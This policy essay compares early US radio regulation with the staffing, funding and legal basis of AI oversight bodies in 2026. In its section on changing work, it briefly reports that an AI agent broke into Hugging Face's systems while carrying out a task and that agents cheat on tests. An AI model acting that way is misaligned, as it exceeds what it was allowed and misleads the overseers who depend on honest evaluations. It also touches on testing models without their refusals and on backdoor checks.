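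The effect of limited time is easiest to isolate in December 1929, when the commission's powers stopped having an end date. That was the main change, since the same five men had been serving since May and Congress had already fixed the year's appropriation. Within about six months the commission had attempted a carefully planned shift of the clear-channel stations and written its code of procedure. Its defeats in court complicate this test too, because they might have led it to write the code that year anyway.

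The commission was no bolder with the networks after its mandate became permanent in December 1929. It could then have enforced its 1928 limit on network programmes, but it dropped the limit.

### Why the large stations kept their advantage

According to Rosen, by about the mid-1930s the networks had attracted all but two of the clear-channel stations and nearly three-quarters of the stations with unlimited hours. Of the 202 educational stations licensed between 1921 and 1936, 164 lost their licences because the government acted against them, they were too weak to continue or a commercial owner took over their frequency.

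If the commission had favoured large stations because it lacked money or staff, the favour should have faded as the commission grew. Rosen instead sees the commercial stations' position strengthening as the commission gained power. The favour was also more than a holdover from the hurried assignments of 1927. In November 1928, when it had five confirmed members and a real budget, the commission reassigned most of the country's stations and gave the large ones the clear channels, their biggest gain yet.

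The commission also had advice. On 17 August 1928 its general counsel, Louis Caldwell, sent the commissioners a memorandum about the proposed plan, which Messere quotes in *The Davis Amendment and The Federal Radio Act of 1927*. He warned that the small stations were "not being treated well", while the "so-called trust stations" were treated best. Some companies kept two or three full-time places on the best channels, while large independent stations in the Middle West had to divide time. The commission issued General Order 40 thirteen days later.

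Rosen explains the record mainly by Hoover's influence. Hoover's appointments are a better explanation than his loans for much of the record after 1928, because the commission kept to his policies once it had its own appropriation. Robinson, whom Coolidge chose over the objections of engineers and the industry, cast the only vote against General Order 40. But one dissent is weak evidence, and the explanation was never properly tested. Hoover advised Coolidge on appointments and later made them himself as president, so most of the commissioners owed their seats to him even when the commission had plenty of money.

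Messere gives more weight to outside pressure. He reads the shortened terms of March 1928 as a warning to the commissioners to carry out the Davis Amendment or lose their jobs. If so, a secure commission should have found it easier to resist. After 1929 the commission no longer faced yearly hearings on its survival, but the amendment's quotas were law and would have applied equally to a permanent body with a large budget.

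Messere also draws on the political scientist Theodore Lowi, who classified policies by how directly they coerce people. Under the 1912 law, licences were not in short supply, so the government could hand them out with little conflict. By 1927 the channels were full and more staff could not create new ones, so station owners had reason to lobby against one another. This part of Messere's argument is more convincing than the part that depends on the commission's insecurity, because it explains why members of Congress kept pressing the commission after its money and mandate were secure.

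The historian Robert McChesney argues instead that commercial stations won because they secured their position before educators and other opponents had organised. If so, the timing of the commission's decisions mattered and its budget hardly did. The reallocation of November 1928 fits this explanation well, since it settled who had the best channels while the non-commercial stations were weak and scattered. The later opposition's failure is harder to interpret. By the early 1930s the critics had organised a campaign against commercial broadcasting, yet they still lost in 1934. Rosen blames the critics themselves, arguing that they attacked favouritism while asking for special treatment, and that their wish for government control on the British model united officials, networks and advertisers against them. McChesney could still be right if the position commercial stations held in 1928 was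 already too strong to undo. The courts had strengthened it by requiring a hearing for each station the commission wanted to move.

The small stations' lack of money probably helped their large competitors more than the commission's did. Many small owners lost by default because they did not travel to Washington for a hearing or pay for an appeal. The cost of equipment also hurt them. WMBO, a small station in Auburn, New York, for example, had bought the cheapest transmitter it could and drifted off its frequency, and the local inspector found no reason to continue its licence.

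If this is right, a richer commission could have made matters worse for small owners. More engineers and lawyers would have let it demand steadier transmitters and hold more formal hearings. Both improved regulation, but a network could pay for a frequency-control crystal and an attorney far more easily than a college could. The commission could have offset some of the expense to small owners by holding more hearings outside Washington, but that would also have required money.

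### What Congress wanted from a licensing commission

Economists and historians have also argued about why Congress gave the commissioners so much discretion. The economist Ronald Coase started the argument in 1959. He held that Congress had made a mistake, because it could have ended radio interference by creating private rights to frequencies that people could buy and sell.

Hazlett (1990), in *The Rationality of U.S. Regulation of the Broadcast Spectrum*, replied that Congress knew what it was doing. The Illinois judge who protected WGN's wavelength in 1926 had shown how private rights could work, and Congress rejected them. Hazlett argues that discretionary licensing gave each influential group a "rent", a gain from holding a privilege that others cannot get. Established broadcasters got free licences and protection from new competitors, and legislators got some control over an increasingly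 important industry. Using figures for 1975, Hazlett estimates that free television licences were by then costing taxpayers nearly $1 billion a year.

If he is right, more money would have made the commission better at protecting the established stations. The commission's 1927 decisions to keep all 732 stations and refuse to widen the broadcast band fit his argument well, although it also had practical reasons for both. The growing advantage of the large stations after 1928 fits well too. The one-year mandate also makes sense on this view, since members of Congress could influence licences more easily while the commissioners needed their approval every year.

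But if Hazlett is right, it is odd that Congress gave up the annual renewal in 1929. The quotas are also hard to reconcile with his account, because the commission used them to close two established Chicago stations in favour of one in Gary. Hazlett could reply that neither station's owner was powerful enough to matter, but General Electric was powerful, and the commission still cut the evening hours of the company's station, WGY, until a court stopped it.

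Moss and Fein (2003), in *Radio Regulation Revisited*, take the lawmakers' public arguments more seriously. They agree that many in Congress understood the alternative of private rights, but think legislators rejected it because a few owners might buy up the limited frequencies and control what the public heard. At a January 1926 hearing, Senator James Couzens of Michigan asked whether one company could take over Chicago by buying its stations. The Commerce Department's solicitor answered that nobody had an absolute right to transfer a licence. Representative Luther Johnson of Texas said that if a trust bought every newspaper, its critics could start new ones, but nobody could start a new radio station once the channels were full.

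Congress also barred foreigners from holding licences. Moss and Fein point out that this reduced the number of possible buyers for existing stations, so it is hard to explain as a favour to the stations' owners. They do not claim to have proved what lawmakers privately wanted, and they accept Hazlett's point that the big broadcasters gained a great deal.

If the commission had shared this fear of concentrated control, it should have used its growing resources against the networks, but from 1928 to 1934 it favoured them. Moss and Fein suggest that regulators preferred commercial stations because their broad programming seemed less likely to dominate opinion than a station devoted to one cause. This is plausible, since the commission dismissed religious and educational stations as "propaganda stations". But it makes the theory hard to refute, because both restraining the networks and favouring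 them would count as evidence for it. The theory explains why Congress chose licensing better than it explains how the commissioners used it.

Hazlett (2014) tried to settle the dispute in *The Rationality of U.S. Regulation of the Broadcast Spectrum in the 1934 Communications Act*. He reasons that by 1934 Congress had watched the commission for seven years and could have changed the law if it disliked the results. Because Congress re-enacted the radio provisions instead, he concludes that it had wanted those results all along. The re-enactment doesn't establish this, because the 1934 bill was mainly meant to put wire communication and radio under one regulator, and reopening the radio law could have delayed it. Members might have disliked the networks' position but preferred keeping the old provisions to a long fight.

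### The limits of one case

Too much changed at once in 1928 to isolate the effect of money. Between late March and the start of July, the commission received four newly confirmed members, regional quotas, a general counsel and funds for engineers. Reception improved after the November reallocation, but transmitters were improving too. Rosen reports that more than 200 broadcasters had crystal control by the end of 1929. The commission had ordered stations to install it, so it was partly responsible for that improvement as well.

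Much of the evidence about shortage also comes from the commission's annual reports, and an agency seeking more money has reason to blame its problems on a lack of it. The commission's counts of staff and hearings are more reliable than its explanations, but nobody kept a national measure of interference that would show how much reception improved each year.

Moss and Fein concede that the large stations' advantage is consistent with several theories, including Hazlett's and their own. According to them, none of the countries that regulated radio differently adopted a private market in frequencies, so the American choice of licensing over such a market probably did not depend on a bargain with American broadcasters. This comparison does not show how a better-funded American commission would have treated small stations.

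The FCC is the closest comparison, because it applied much the same law with a larger staff and no end date. Its later history partly supports Hazlett. He notes in a 1998 article that regulators kept choosing among applicants in hearings until 1981, and that when Congress authorised auctions in 1993 it left out radio and television licences. He attributes this partly to the regulators' interest in influencing what stations broadcast. But in 1941 the FCC issued rules against network practices that it thought harmed the public, something the radio commission had never managed. A secure budget and mandate may have helped the FCC confront the networks, but it took until its seventh year to do so.

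## The staff, money and legal basis of AI oversight bodies in 2026

In late 2026 no American agency licenses frontier AI models the way the radio commission licensed stations. The closest federal equivalent is a small centre in the Commerce Department, which tests models when their developers agree. Britain has a similar institute with much more money. The European Union and New York State have passed laws that bind developers, and each has an office to help apply them. In October 2026 President Donald Trump announced an AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force.

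The Commerce Department's centre has had three names. It was the AI Safety Institute under President Joe Biden, and Trump's Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). On 29 September 2026 Trump's executive order *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (White House, 2026) adopted the term "super intelligence" for AI. The centre then became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). A House bill would rename it again and restore the initials CAISI, which remain the most convenient short name. The centre is part of NIST, which, as the Bureau of Standards, lent the radio commission its first chief engineer.

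| | CAISI (US) | AI Security Institute (UK) | AI Office (EU) | RAISE Act office (New York) | Super Intelligence Force (US) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Commerce Department decision | Government decision, 2023 | European Commission decision, 2024, with powers from the AI Act | State law, in force from 1 January 2027 | President's decision, October 2026 |
| End date | None, but the executive can reshape it | None, but the executive can reshape it | None | Not found | Report due in 120 days; end date not found |
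| Money | $10m appropriated for fiscal 2026; about $15m with a loan (July 2026) | Roughly $80m to $90m a year (estimate from 2026 press comparisons) | Not found | Not found | Not found |
| Total staff | Not found | More than three times CAISI's (July 2026) | Not found | Not found | Not found |
| Technical staff | Not found | Not found | Not found | Not found | Not found |
| Head | NIST's director, acting (November 2026) | Interim director, appointed September 2025 | Not found | Not found | Director of National Intelligence, alongside his main job |
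| Access to models | By agreement | By agreement | Can demand it | Not found | No power reported |
| Outside help | Developers, other agencies, guest researchers, non-profits | Developers | Can use independent experts | Not found | Members from other agencies, two outside participants |

### An office without a statute

Congress has given CAISI money but has not written its duties into law. CAISI's founding document is a Commerce Department announcement, in which Lutnick complained that officials had used national security as a cover for censorship and regulation. He promised that the centre would evaluate commercial AI systems and "enhance U.S. innovation".

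The centre's official page, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, still lists duties that serve both aims. CAISI negotiates voluntary agreements with developers and leads unclassified tests of whether models create risks in cybersecurity, biosecurity or chemical weapons. It examines foreign models for hidden backdoors and helps to write voluntary standards. It is also supposed to protect American technology from "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments, so it argues abroad for the companies whose products it tests.

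No statute prevented the administration from intervening, and it did so repeatedly in 2026. In April the White House removed CAISI's new director, Collin Burns, four days after he started. Burns had been a researcher at Anthropic, and people attributed his removal partly to the administration's dislike of the company, according to *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, a Transformer article in favour of a stronger centre. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months. *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026) reported that Arvind Raman, the director of NIST, would take over as acting head. Raman was still doing both jobs in November.

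In June, according to Transformer, the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments of models, and by August members of Congress were asking why. The halt may not have covered everything, since in late November NIST still listed an assessment of GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released on 16 June. CAISI may have published it just before the halt, or the administration may have objected less to criticism of a Chinese model.

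The centre also had little influence on the biggest decisions of the year. The Commerce Department put export controls on Anthropic's models Mythos and Fable. CAISI had apparently tested one of them only days before it went offline, and Fall reportedly received a briefing on what that model could do. But Transformer describes a contest over the outcome among people close to the president, including his chief of staff, the Treasury Secretary and business leaders. The centre played a similarly small part when the administration delayed and then approved OpenAI's GPT-5.6.

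In October the administration planned to move three of CAISI's senior officials to the White House, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, which cites The Information. They would report to Michael Kratsios, who directs the Office of Science and Technology Policy, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. Lutnick had invited both men six months earlier to help manage the centre. A month later, two former officials told the Associated Press that CAISI's officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office (ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, 2026).

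Critics fear that the White House could alter or suppress findings to please the industry. Others think that closer contact with the president could bring the centre more attention and money. The critics' worry has more support so far, because the centre lost a director and stopped publishing before the move, while its appropriation stayed the same. Kratsios's office cannot easily provide more money, because its budget for fiscal 2026 was only $8 million, according to the House Science Committee (2026).

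### What $10 million a year pays for

Congress gave CAISI $10 million for fiscal 2026, the same as in each of the two previous years. This was a maximum, since the budget agreement, as Federal Budget IQ quotes it, set aside "no less than" $55 million for NIST's AI research and "up to" $10 million for the centre. CAISI could therefore receive at most about half of one per cent of NIST's $1.85 billion. In April Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and more than 20 other organisations, including universities and trade associations, asked the House to increase funding for NIST and CAISI.

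The centre also received a $10 million loan from the Technology Modernization Fund, which finances improvements to federal computer systems. The loan is spread over two years and raised CAISI's funding for 2026 to about $15 million. It will not help pay salaries after the two years unless somebody renews it.

Britain spends far more. Transformer reports that the UK institute has almost six times CAISI's funding, while ABC News reports that CAISI's $10 million is about one-eighth of the British budget. The ratios probably differ because Transformer's includes the loan, which brings CAISI's funding to $15 million. Both then suggest a British budget of $80 million to $90 million. Even with more than three times CAISI's staff, the UK institute has nearly twice as much money per employee. It can spend the difference on better pay, computing or outside contractors.

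CAISI's workload is large for its budget. By December 2025 it had seventeen tasks under Trump's AI Action Plan, according to Executive Gov's *NIST’s CAISI Seeks Partners to Advance AI Action Plan Priorities*. Split equally among them, $10 million would come to less than $600,000 each. CAISI was looking for help from guest researchers and non-profit organisations as well as federal employees. According to NIST, it has since signed a research agreement with one non-profit, OpenMined, and an agreement with the General Services Administration to help evaluate AI that the government buys.

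The centre lacks staff more than it lacks ability. People in Washington widely regard its technical staff as among the best in the city, according to Transformer. Its head of AI safety, Paul Christiano, previously led OpenAI's work on alignment, or getting models to do what their developers intend.

### Access by agreement and access by law

CAISI needs developers' help to test their models properly. A model sold to the public normally refuses requests such as help with a cyberattack. To learn what the model could do if somebody got round those refusals, a tester needs a version without them, which only the developer can supply. In NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* (May 2026), which announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, CAISI said that developers frequently provided such versions.

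By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models. Specialists from other agencies can take part, and the agreements allow tests in classified settings. Voluntary access has therefore given the government a good deal of information, but a developer that dislikes the results can ignore them or stop cooperating. Outsiders also have trouble finding out what the companies have promised. Later in May, the Commerce Department removed the details of the agreements from its website without explanation.

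The British institute also works by agreement. It is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology and has no direct regulatory powers. But Transformer reports that it works closely with other government bodies, such as the National Cyber Security Centre, and that its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also advises the prime minister on AI. Its interim director came from GCHQ, the communications intelligence agency.

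The documents that OpenAI and Anthropic published with GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable list several weaknesses found by the British institute but none found by CAISI. This is some evidence that the British institute, the larger of the two, does more useful testing. It is not conclusive, because the companies choose what to publish and CAISI can test models in classified settings.

The EU has gone further. Under its AI Act of 2024, the European Commission, which includes the AI Office, can demand documents from developers of general-purpose models, test the models itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and require access to the source code. It can also order a developer to reduce a serious risk or withdraw a model, and fine it up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission has been able to enforce the rules for these models only since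 2 August 2026, so it is too early to judge how well the office uses its powers.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires large developers to publish their plans for managing serious risks and to report safety incidents to the state. It also creates an office in the Department of Financial Services, which regulates banks and insurers. The office will receive information that CAISI can only request. But plans and incident reports are no substitute for testing a model, and someone with technical knowledge will still have to judge whether the company's account is right.

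### The Super Intelligence Force

Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force after executives from leading AI companies signed a voluntary safety agreement at the White House in September. He had asked the companies for "tremendous self-policing", but ABC News reported in November that the administration had not explained how it would check on them.

The force is a committee of people with other full-time jobs. Its chairman, Jay Clayton, is Director of National Intelligence. Mint's *From Jay Clayton to Andrew Ferguson* names three other leaders. Ferguson chairs the Federal Trade Commission, Emil Michael runs research and engineering at the Pentagon, and Scott Kupor heads the government's personnel office. The Vice President and the Defense Secretary are also members.

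The White House has published few details, so most public information comes from press accounts of the charter. According to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*, the force has 120 days to report on AI risks, standards for advanced models and the possible harm from too much regulation. The report is therefore due in early 2027. The charter also suggests examining whether the law should require AI laboratories to tell the government about security breaches and attempts to bypass safeguards.

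Such a requirement would help CAISI, which now depends on what companies choose to tell it, but the force can only recommend it. Lori Trahan, a Democratic representative from Massachusetts, objected that the force was not a durable strategy because Congress had not authorised it. The force's senior members can get other agencies' attention more easily than CAISI can, but they have little time for technical work.

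### Competing with AI companies for staff

In July 2026 OSTP director Kratsios told a House committee that the government struggles to recruit people who can test AI models because they could easily earn more in the private sector. He wanted CAISI to attract them for temporary "tours of duty" in government. FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* reports that he thought this would take more money.

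Kratsios gave no salary figures, so the ones here are illustrative. If an experienced AI researcher cost the centre $250,000 a year, including benefits, its entire $10 million appropriation would pay for 40 such people and leave nothing for computing, offices or travel. If the centre had to offer $500,000 to compete with a company, it could afford 20. Whatever the actual salaries, each increase in pay reduces the number of people the centre can hire.

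CAISI also needs several kinds of expertise. On its recruitment page, NIST asks for software engineers, AI researchers, cyber and biosecurity experts, and computational and structural biologists. A biologist probably costs less to hire than an AI researcher, but the centre needs both to judge whether a model could help somebody make a weapon. The centre has an office in Washington and another in San Francisco, near many of the companies. The San Francisco office should make it easier to hire people who do not want to move, but also easier for the companies to hire them back.

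Tours of duty would reduce the financial sacrifice for each person. But the centre would regularly lose staff who had just learned how it worked, and many of its evaluators would have recently worked for a company they were testing or would hope to work for one soon. Short stays are more practical if a permanent group keeps the testing methods and records. CAISI's leadership has changed too often in 2026 to provide much continuity.

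Burns was willing to leave Anthropic for the centre, and Christiano stayed there through a change of administration, but the White House removed Burns. A specialist considering a job there after April would have had to worry about political disapproval as well as a lower salary. A larger budget would help with the salary but would not reassure a candidate whose previous employer was out of favour.

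### How quickly models, budgets and laws change

CAISI evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model, in April 2026, and Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in mid-June. In the same few months the centre also had to deal with Mythos, Fable and GPT-5.6. The budget process is much slower. Fiscal 2026 began on 1 October 2025, but congressional negotiators did not publish the agreement containing CAISI's $10 million until January, so a manager who wanted to hire that autumn did not yet know how much money there would be.

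The work is also changing because many companies now deploy models as agents, which carry out a series of actions on computers instead of only answering questions. A test of a chatbot's answers cannot show whether an agent will break into a system while carrying out a task. In July OpenAI disclosed that its technology had done this to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and software. Agents can also cheat on tests, as CAISI's researchers have described on the centre's blog. So the centre needs people who can design new tests, and cannot just buy one set and repeat it for every model.

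Representatives introduced the main bill on CAISI on 18 June 2026, and the House Science Committee approved it unanimously only about a week later. The next stages are slower. Both chambers have to pass the bill and the appropriations committees have to find the money before the centre can start to hire.

Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the Institute for Law and AI, told Transformer that policy tends to stand still for long periods and then change quickly, often after something frightening happens. This describes 2026 fairly well. Alarm over Mythos increased interest in a permanent testing body, and at the July hearing the bill's sponsor cited the attack on Hugging Face as a reason to act. If Bullock is right, Congress may not have time at the next opportunity to design an agency from scratch, and would probably use whichever bill was ready.

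### The bills in Congress

The bill the committee approved, H.R. 9363, is U.S. Congress' *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026). Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced it with support from both parties. It would give CAISI a basis in law by amending the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020, according to the House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363*.

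Under the bill, companies could choose whether to take part in testing, and the centre would have no power to regulate them, according to a summary by Modern Action. The bill's main benefit would be stability, because an administration would need Congress to abolish the centre. It could still appoint a weak director or ignore the results. The bill also orders a study of whether to move CAISI out of NIST and give it more authority.

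Roll Call (2026) reports that the bill would authorise $20 million a year from fiscal 2027 to fiscal 2032, but Congress would still have to appropriate the money separately each year. The figure is double the present appropriation but only a third more than the $15 million CAISI had in 2026, and roughly a quarter of the British institute's budget.

Obernolte thinks the centre will need about $100 million a year. FedScoop reports that he offered an amendment for that amount and then withdrew it, saying that nobody could yet know the exact need. Transformer's sources say he withdrew it because House rules stop a bill from exceeding a ceiling set by the Appropriations Committee, which was $20 million for CAISI. Both explanations may be true, but the second suggests that agreement on the Science Committee was not enough. Its senior Democrat, Zoe Lofgren, said she would have supported the larger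 sum.

The centre's legal basis might also be temporary. According to PRIA, which summarises bills for the public, the section authorising CAISI would end five years after the bill became law. Any bill not passed before the present Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse. If H.R. 9363 became law just before then, the section would expire around the start of 2032, about a quarter of the way through the last fiscal year for which the bill authorises money. Five years is much longer than the radio commission's original licensing mandate, and would give a new employee more security than CAISI can offer now.

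Another House bill, H.R. 8516, would write the centre into law, but would require NIST's director to set it up only if money was available ("subject to the availability of appropriations", according to the text on Bill Sponsor).

The Great American AI Act, drafted by Obernolte and Trahan, is more ambitious and runs to 269 pages, according to Cybersecurity Dive. It would require frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish reports on the risks of their models. Each would also have to hire a private auditor licensed by CAISI to check its compliance. The draft would authorise $100 million for CAISI and move it out of NIST but keep it in the Commerce Department.

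This would bring CAISI closer to being a regulator, but it would license the auditors instead of the models. Private auditors could pay higher salaries than the government and expand faster, which would ease CAISI's recruitment problem. But developers would be paying their own auditors. They also would not have to follow the auditors' recommendations, so a company could publish an unfavorable audit and release its model anyway.

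The draft has little chance in the present Congress. It would override some state AI laws, and most Democrats thought this part went too far. Its sponsors have tried to pass other parts separately, and the sections on auditors could return after the November elections. Some members of the Science Committee have discussed moving CAISI to the Department of Energy, which has national security experience and a supercomputing agreement with AI companies, or to the State or Defense departments. They worry that the Commerce Department's duty to promote economic growth could conflict with CAISI's safety work.

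## What the radio record suggests for a frontier AI agency

Few writers have compared the regulation of AI with early radio regulation in any detail. The most direct comparison is Topper's opinion article *Why we need a Federal Artificial Intelligence Commission*, which starts from the radio interference of the 1920s. Topper thinks the most important part of the Radio Act was the principle that the airwaves belonged to the public, and wants Congress to create a commission for AI. CSIS's *Four Lessons from Historical Tech Regulation to Aid AI Policymaking* draws on the regulation of earlier technologies more generally. The radio record is more useful for deciding how to set up an AI commission than for deciding whether to create one.

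### Where AI differs from radio

Listeners could hear when radio regulation was failing. The Federal Radio Commission learned from their complaints where to look, and in its first months it followed them closely. It wrote in its first annual report that it had worked "almost exclusively" on broadcasting until the end of June 1927. It considered ships' radio and radiotelegraphy vastly important but less urgent.

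A short-handed AI agency that let complaints guide it in this way would probably spend its time on faults that users notice. Nothing alerts users when a model becomes able to help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon. The agency has to test for such abilities, and those tests depend on the developer's cooperation.

There were 732 broadcasting stations in 1927, and most stayed in one place, where an inspector could find them. Only a handful of companies develop frontier AI, so an agency could get to know each one well and would not need a large office to process applications. But each company can afford excellent lawyers, and losing the cooperation of even one would leave a large gap in what the agency knew.

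Mistakes are also harder to reverse with AI. A radio station's interference stopped when the station closed. If a developer publishes a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), other people can copy them, and nobody can recall the copies.

The legal argument for radio licensing depended on the shortage of frequencies. The American Historical Association's pamphlet *How Far Should the Government Control Radio?* (1946) quotes a congressman who thought the public's right to service "superior to the right of any individual to use the ether". One company's AI model does not stop another's from working, so an AI licensing law would need a different justification, presumably the danger to other people.

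Radio and AI are more alike in how the government has to set up a regulator. As with radio, Congress would have to find scarce specialists quickly for an AI agency, and the companies would know more than the regulator. The radio record is therefore a better guide to money, staff and procedure than to whether Congress should license AI models.

### An expiry date or a review date

The commission's short mandate made it harder to plan and to attract senior specialists, although it could still hire clerks. This supports making an AI agency permanent and setting a date for Congress to review its work.

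Still, a temporary agency may be the only kind that can pass. Congress created the radio commission because the one-year clause gave the House and the Senate each the regulator it wanted for part of the time. *Sunsets and Federal Lawmaking* (Fagan and Bilgel, 2015) examines whether bills with time limits are more likely to pass in general, using 1,025 randomly selected bills from the Congress of 2007 to 2009. About 31 per cent had a time limit, and 13 per cent of those became law, compared with 5 per cent of the permanent bills.

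The gap could be misleading, because sponsors may add a sunset clause, which ends a law on a set date unless Congress renews it, when a bill is in trouble. Fagan and Bilgel therefore used the number of children each legislator had, assuming that it affected the choice of a sunset clause but had no separate effect on the bill's chances. They estimated that adding a sunset clause raised a bill's chance of passing by about 60 per cent. The assumption is doubtful, since legislators with more children may also differ in age, seniority or party, all of which can affect a bill's chances.

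Underhill and Ayres (2022), in *Sunsets Are for Suckers*, used a randomised experiment instead. In autumn 2019 they showed 1,639 American adults a proposed law on drug overdoses or on the health of Medicaid patients. Some versions had no sunset clause, some would expire in 2025, and others would expire unless an evaluation showed that the law had worked. The laws had a liberal, conservative or neutral slant. Sunset clauses did not increase support overall. They made liberals more willing to accept conservative laws, but did not make conservatives more willing to accept liberal ones.

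The participants were not legislators and had nothing to bargain over, so the experiment does not rule out a deal like the one in 1926. But it suggests that the sponsors of an AI bill should not expect a sunset clause alone to win over opponents. They should offer one only in exchange for votes.

Temporary laws can also help legislators correct mistakes. *Temporary Legislation* (Gersen 2007) argues that they are especially suitable for newly recognised risks, when Congress knows little and the public may overreact. By the time the law expires, legislators have more information and the alarm may have passed. Companies also have to ask for renewal, which gives them more reason to tell the truth the first time. That incentive would be valuable for AI, because developers know much more about their models than Congress does.

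Gersen tested the argument on the laws that followed the attacks of 11 September 2001 and found mixed results. One of those laws created a temporary federal programme that shared insurers' losses from terrorism. Congress considered several renewal bills and chose a moderate one, which made the government's help harder to trigger and set another expiry date. But the hearings included little discussion of the insurers' earlier campaign for similar help with natural disasters, which about 300 firms had supported in the 1980s. Gersen admits that this is "something of an embarrassment" for his theory that repeated dealings produce honest information.

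Kysar (2011) doubts that sunset clauses usually give lawmakers better information or more flexibility. She thinks they make planning harder and give interest groups and legislators more chances to bargain for favours. Fagan and Faure (2012), in *The Role of Lawmakers, Lobbyists, and Scholars*, reply that her argument is convincing for taxes, but that in other fields the choice depends on the circumstances. The 1929 radio hearings, which hurriedly examined a questionable grant of short-wave channels, give both sides some support.

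An expiry date also discourages investments that pay off slowly, and Gersen's simplest model shows by how much. Suppose a law produces a benefit v every year, and people multiply the value of each later year by a discount factor δ, which is less than 1. If nobody expects Congress to repeal or extend the law, its present value is:

Permanent law: v ÷ (1 − δ)

Law lasting k years: v × (1 − δᵏ) ÷ (1 − δ)

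The temporary law is therefore worth 1 − δᵏ of the permanent one. If δ is 0.9, that comes to 10 per cent for one year, 41 per cent for five years and 65 per cent for ten. The same calculation applies to a secure testing laboratory, or to the years a specialist spends learning the agency's methods. It also shows an advantage of temporary laws, which is that a company has less reason to lobby for a favour that will last only a year.

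The chance of renewal depends partly on what happens if Congress does nothing. *The Pivotal Politics of Temporary Legislation* models renewal and concludes that it depends on whether key legislators can accept the permanent law that would apply after expiry, not on the temporary policy itself. In 1928 the radio commission's powers were due to go to Hoover's department, so senators who distrusted Hoover had a strong reason to vote for renewal. If an AI agency's powers ended with no successor, a company that wanted no regulator would only have to delay the renewal bill. An expiry clause should therefore leave the agency's rules in force and name another body to apply them.

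Adler and Walker (2020) propose that Congress reauthorise important laws at regular intervals. According to The Regulatory Review's *Reinvigorating Congressional Reauthorization*, they worry that political gridlock leaves agencies using old statutes to solve new problems, and they think expiry dates would give Congress a reason to update those statutes. This is a serious objection to a permanent AI agency, because a law written in 2027 could be out of date within a few years.

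The states' experience is discouraging, though. Underhill and Ayres report that 36 states introduced regular sunset reviews of their agencies between 1976 and 1982, but a survey published in 1990 found that 12 had stopped. The reviews took time and money, attracted lobbyists and closed fewer agencies than expected. A newer study by Jones and Quandt is more favourable. Quandt reports in *The Economic Effects of Sunset Laws* that reviews of whole agencies had the most consistent economic benefits, but that these benefits depended on a believable threat of expiry. The Cicero Institute's *Do Sunset Laws Actually Work?* adds that the legislature must be able to carry out the reviews. The institute employs Quandt and is promoting his research, but this condition makes the finding less favourable to sunset laws.

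Congress could get much of the benefit of an expiry date by applying it to the agency's technical rules instead of the agency. Tennessee has a similar system, in which administrative rules lapse within a year unless the legislature renews them. Congress would struggle to review detailed AI testing rules every year, so the agency could readopt or replace them. Congress would also keep a regular check through the budget. The Constitution limits army appropriations to two years, and Alexander Hamilton argued that this would force Congress to debate the need for an army in public, even though the army itself had no expiry date.

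The radio record offers little evidence of how fast an AI agency's rules would become outdated. The broadcast band had the same 96 channels for as long as the commission existed, whereas CAISI's testing work has changed within months.

### Money in the founding act or in a later bill

The commission had to start on money that Hoover transferred to it, because the bill with its own appropriation failed. The Radio Act, as passed, let the commission hire lawyers, examiners and experts, but only "as from time to time may be appropriated for by Congress". An AI agency's founding act should appropriate enough money for its first two or three years.

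House rules normally keep appropriations out of bills that create agencies. The rule makes sense because the members who decide on spending have to compare the new agency with everything else the government pays for. Adding money could also lose the bill votes. Sponsors who wanted to include money would have to get the rule waived or create the agency in an appropriations bill.

Some people might even prefer an agency with few resources. Gersen describes an argument by Roger Noll and James Krier that politicians can resist public panic by giving detailed procedures to a "resource-poor agency". The agency then moves slowly, and the panic passes before it can do much harm. The radio commission moved slowly, and its lack of resources may have saved some small stations from closure in 1927.

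This argument is weaker for AI because the agency would have to test models to find out whether the panic was justified. Without money for tests, it could not confirm a danger or reassure anyone that a model was safe, and the White House or Congress might act on the first frightening report. An underfunded agency with the power to delay a model might also leave developers waiting for months.

The radio commission spent most of its early money on salaries, and its members could make up for some missing staff by working harder. A frontier AI agency's evaluators would also need computing power and secure facilities, which longer hours can't replace. Congress could charge developers fees, as it does in some other industries, but so few companies would be paying that losing one could damage the budget. That would give the agency a reason to avoid offending any of them.

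### Empty and unconfirmed seats

The commission kept working when the Senate had confirmed only one member, but it lost technical knowledge when two members died. A later tied vote left the refusal of an applicant in place. The AI agency's founding act should therefore specify who acts when a seat is empty, how many members make a quorum, and what happens after a tie.

Vacant leadership posts are common enough to plan for. The Center for Presidential Transition's *Recent Academic Research Confirms Detrimental Effects of Leadership Vacancies* (2024) reports that at any given time at least 30 per cent of leadership jobs in Cabinet departments have no confirmed appointee.

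Piper and Lewis (2023), in *Do Vacancies Hurt Federal Agency Performance?*, compared vacancies during Trump's first term with a 2020 survey in which federal executives rated their own agencies. Agencies whose top posts had been empty for three or four years scored about one standard deviation lower than those with confirmed leaders. If the scores follow a bell curve, a drop of that size would put an average agency below about five out of six others. Piper and Lewis attribute the gap partly to less long-term planning.

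Executives unhappy about having no leader may judge their own agency harshly. Richardson, Piper and Lewis (2026), in *Measuring the Impact of Appointee Vacancies on US Federal Agency Performance*, avoided this problem by using ratings from executives who work closely with an agency. They also found lower scores where posts were vacant. But both studies report correlations, and an agency already in trouble may find it harder to attract a leader.

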